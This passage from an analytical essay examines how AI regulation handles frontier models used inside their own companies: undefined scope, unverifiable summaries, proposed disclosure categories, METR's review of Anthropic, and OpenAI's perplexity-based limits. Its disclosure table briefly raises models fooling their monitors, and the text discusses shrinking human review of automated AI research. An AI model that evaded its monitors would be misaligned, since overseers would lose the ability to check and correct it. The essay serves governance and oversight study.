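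*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three weaknesses in these rules, beginning with their scope. Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Tens of thousands of agents working on a company's code would surely count, but a small team using a new model for a month to design the next one might not, even though that could matter more. In the EU, the AI Act probably covers a model that its developer builds into a system for its own use, but nobody has tested this reading.

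The rules also suit products that change only when a company releases a new version. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then in February trains it further on company code and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, yet the company can decide that no single change was big enough to report. The quarterly summary would eventually mention the model, but each summary goes out of date sooner as progress speeds up.

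The third weakness is that regulators can't check what they receive. Both state laws call for summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test data. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. The bill's main penalty would be to block a model's release, which would do little to deter a company that never planned to release it. American drug companies, by contrast, must send regulators their trial plans before they test a new drug on people.

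One possible fix is to apply the rules based on what a model does, such as whether staff rely on it for important work or whether it can reach sensitive systems. But regulators would then have to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might miss the danger, because thousands of agents rewriting advertisements could use more computing than a few agents changing the code that trains the next model.

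### Four kinds of disclosure

California asks for a summary but doesn't specify what it should contain, so Charnock and colleagues try to specify it themselves. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for work that shapes its research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Stix and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes models customers can use.

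| Kind of disclosure | Examples of what a company would answer |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far does the model exceed public ones in areas such as hacking? How much of the company's internal computing does it use? |
| Usage | Which tasks does it do? How long does it work without a person directing it? |
| Safety measures | What monitors it, and has the company tried to make it fool the monitors? |
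| Governance | What may staff not use it for? Who has access? |

They would put four items first: how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards apply, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last item would be especially useful for tracking the automation of AI research. If a company reported that the share had fallen from 90% to 20% in a year, outsiders would learn that people were losing oversight of the process, but nothing about how to train a model.

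Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of its models changes significantly. They recognise that disclosure could feed a race, since rivals might follow a company that announced it had moved a large part of its computing to internal research, so they would give such details to regulators or trusted reviewers and publish only a general summary.

They admit that a report may be hard to verify, but think that companies have weak incentives to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, because a false statement endangers the company only if somebody later discovers the truth, and the public can discover little about a model it never sees.

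### Reviewers inside the company

An outside reviewer can help people better understand a company's account. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It found weaknesses that a legislator could have missed in the staff survey Anthropic relied on, including its sample size and the wording of its questions.

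Reviewers see much more when they have access, as METR did during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. METR still depends on their permission, and a company that disliked a review could decline the next one.

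Even with that much access, METR's researchers disagreed about how to read some of the results. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's central estimate falls just short of that threshold. To decide the matter, outsiders would need the evidence that Anthropic removed.

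Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, people from other organisations who would work inside the company. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said that METR's review was separate from this commitment and had begun well before it. Embedded evaluators could follow a model as it changed, which neither a quarterly summary nor a single review can do. They could also warn a regulator privately, which would help rivals less than public disclosure would. But the public would mostly see only the evaluators' verdict, and would have to trust that they had seen enough to reach it and were free to publish it.

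### A number that everyone can follow

OpenAI disclosed more publicly in November. Pachocki wrote in the essay OpenAI published that the perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The company also had a practical reason to disclose. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other developers held themselves to similar standards. This resembles the private case in the race model, where companies can't see each other's capabilities, except that here they can't see each other's caution either.

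Developers could pass the first of OpenAI's proposed limits only after reaching a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, companies have no definite terms to agree to.

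The chart informs everyone, but it can also mislead. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed almost all of the gains from reasoning models in that time. Pachocki would combine such a limit with other tests.

He also notes that no model can reach a perfect score, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Near that floor, a small improvement in the score could mean a large improvement in ability, so the chart might appear to level off while the models were becoming much more dangerous.

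Microsoft's figure was comparable partly because its models split text into tokens the same way as OpenAI's. Most developers split text differently, which changes the score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring how well a model predicts each byte of text instead. That would remove the difference in tokens, but developers would still need a common set of test data. Someone would have to keep it from them until the test, because a model that has seen the text in training will predict it well without being more capable.
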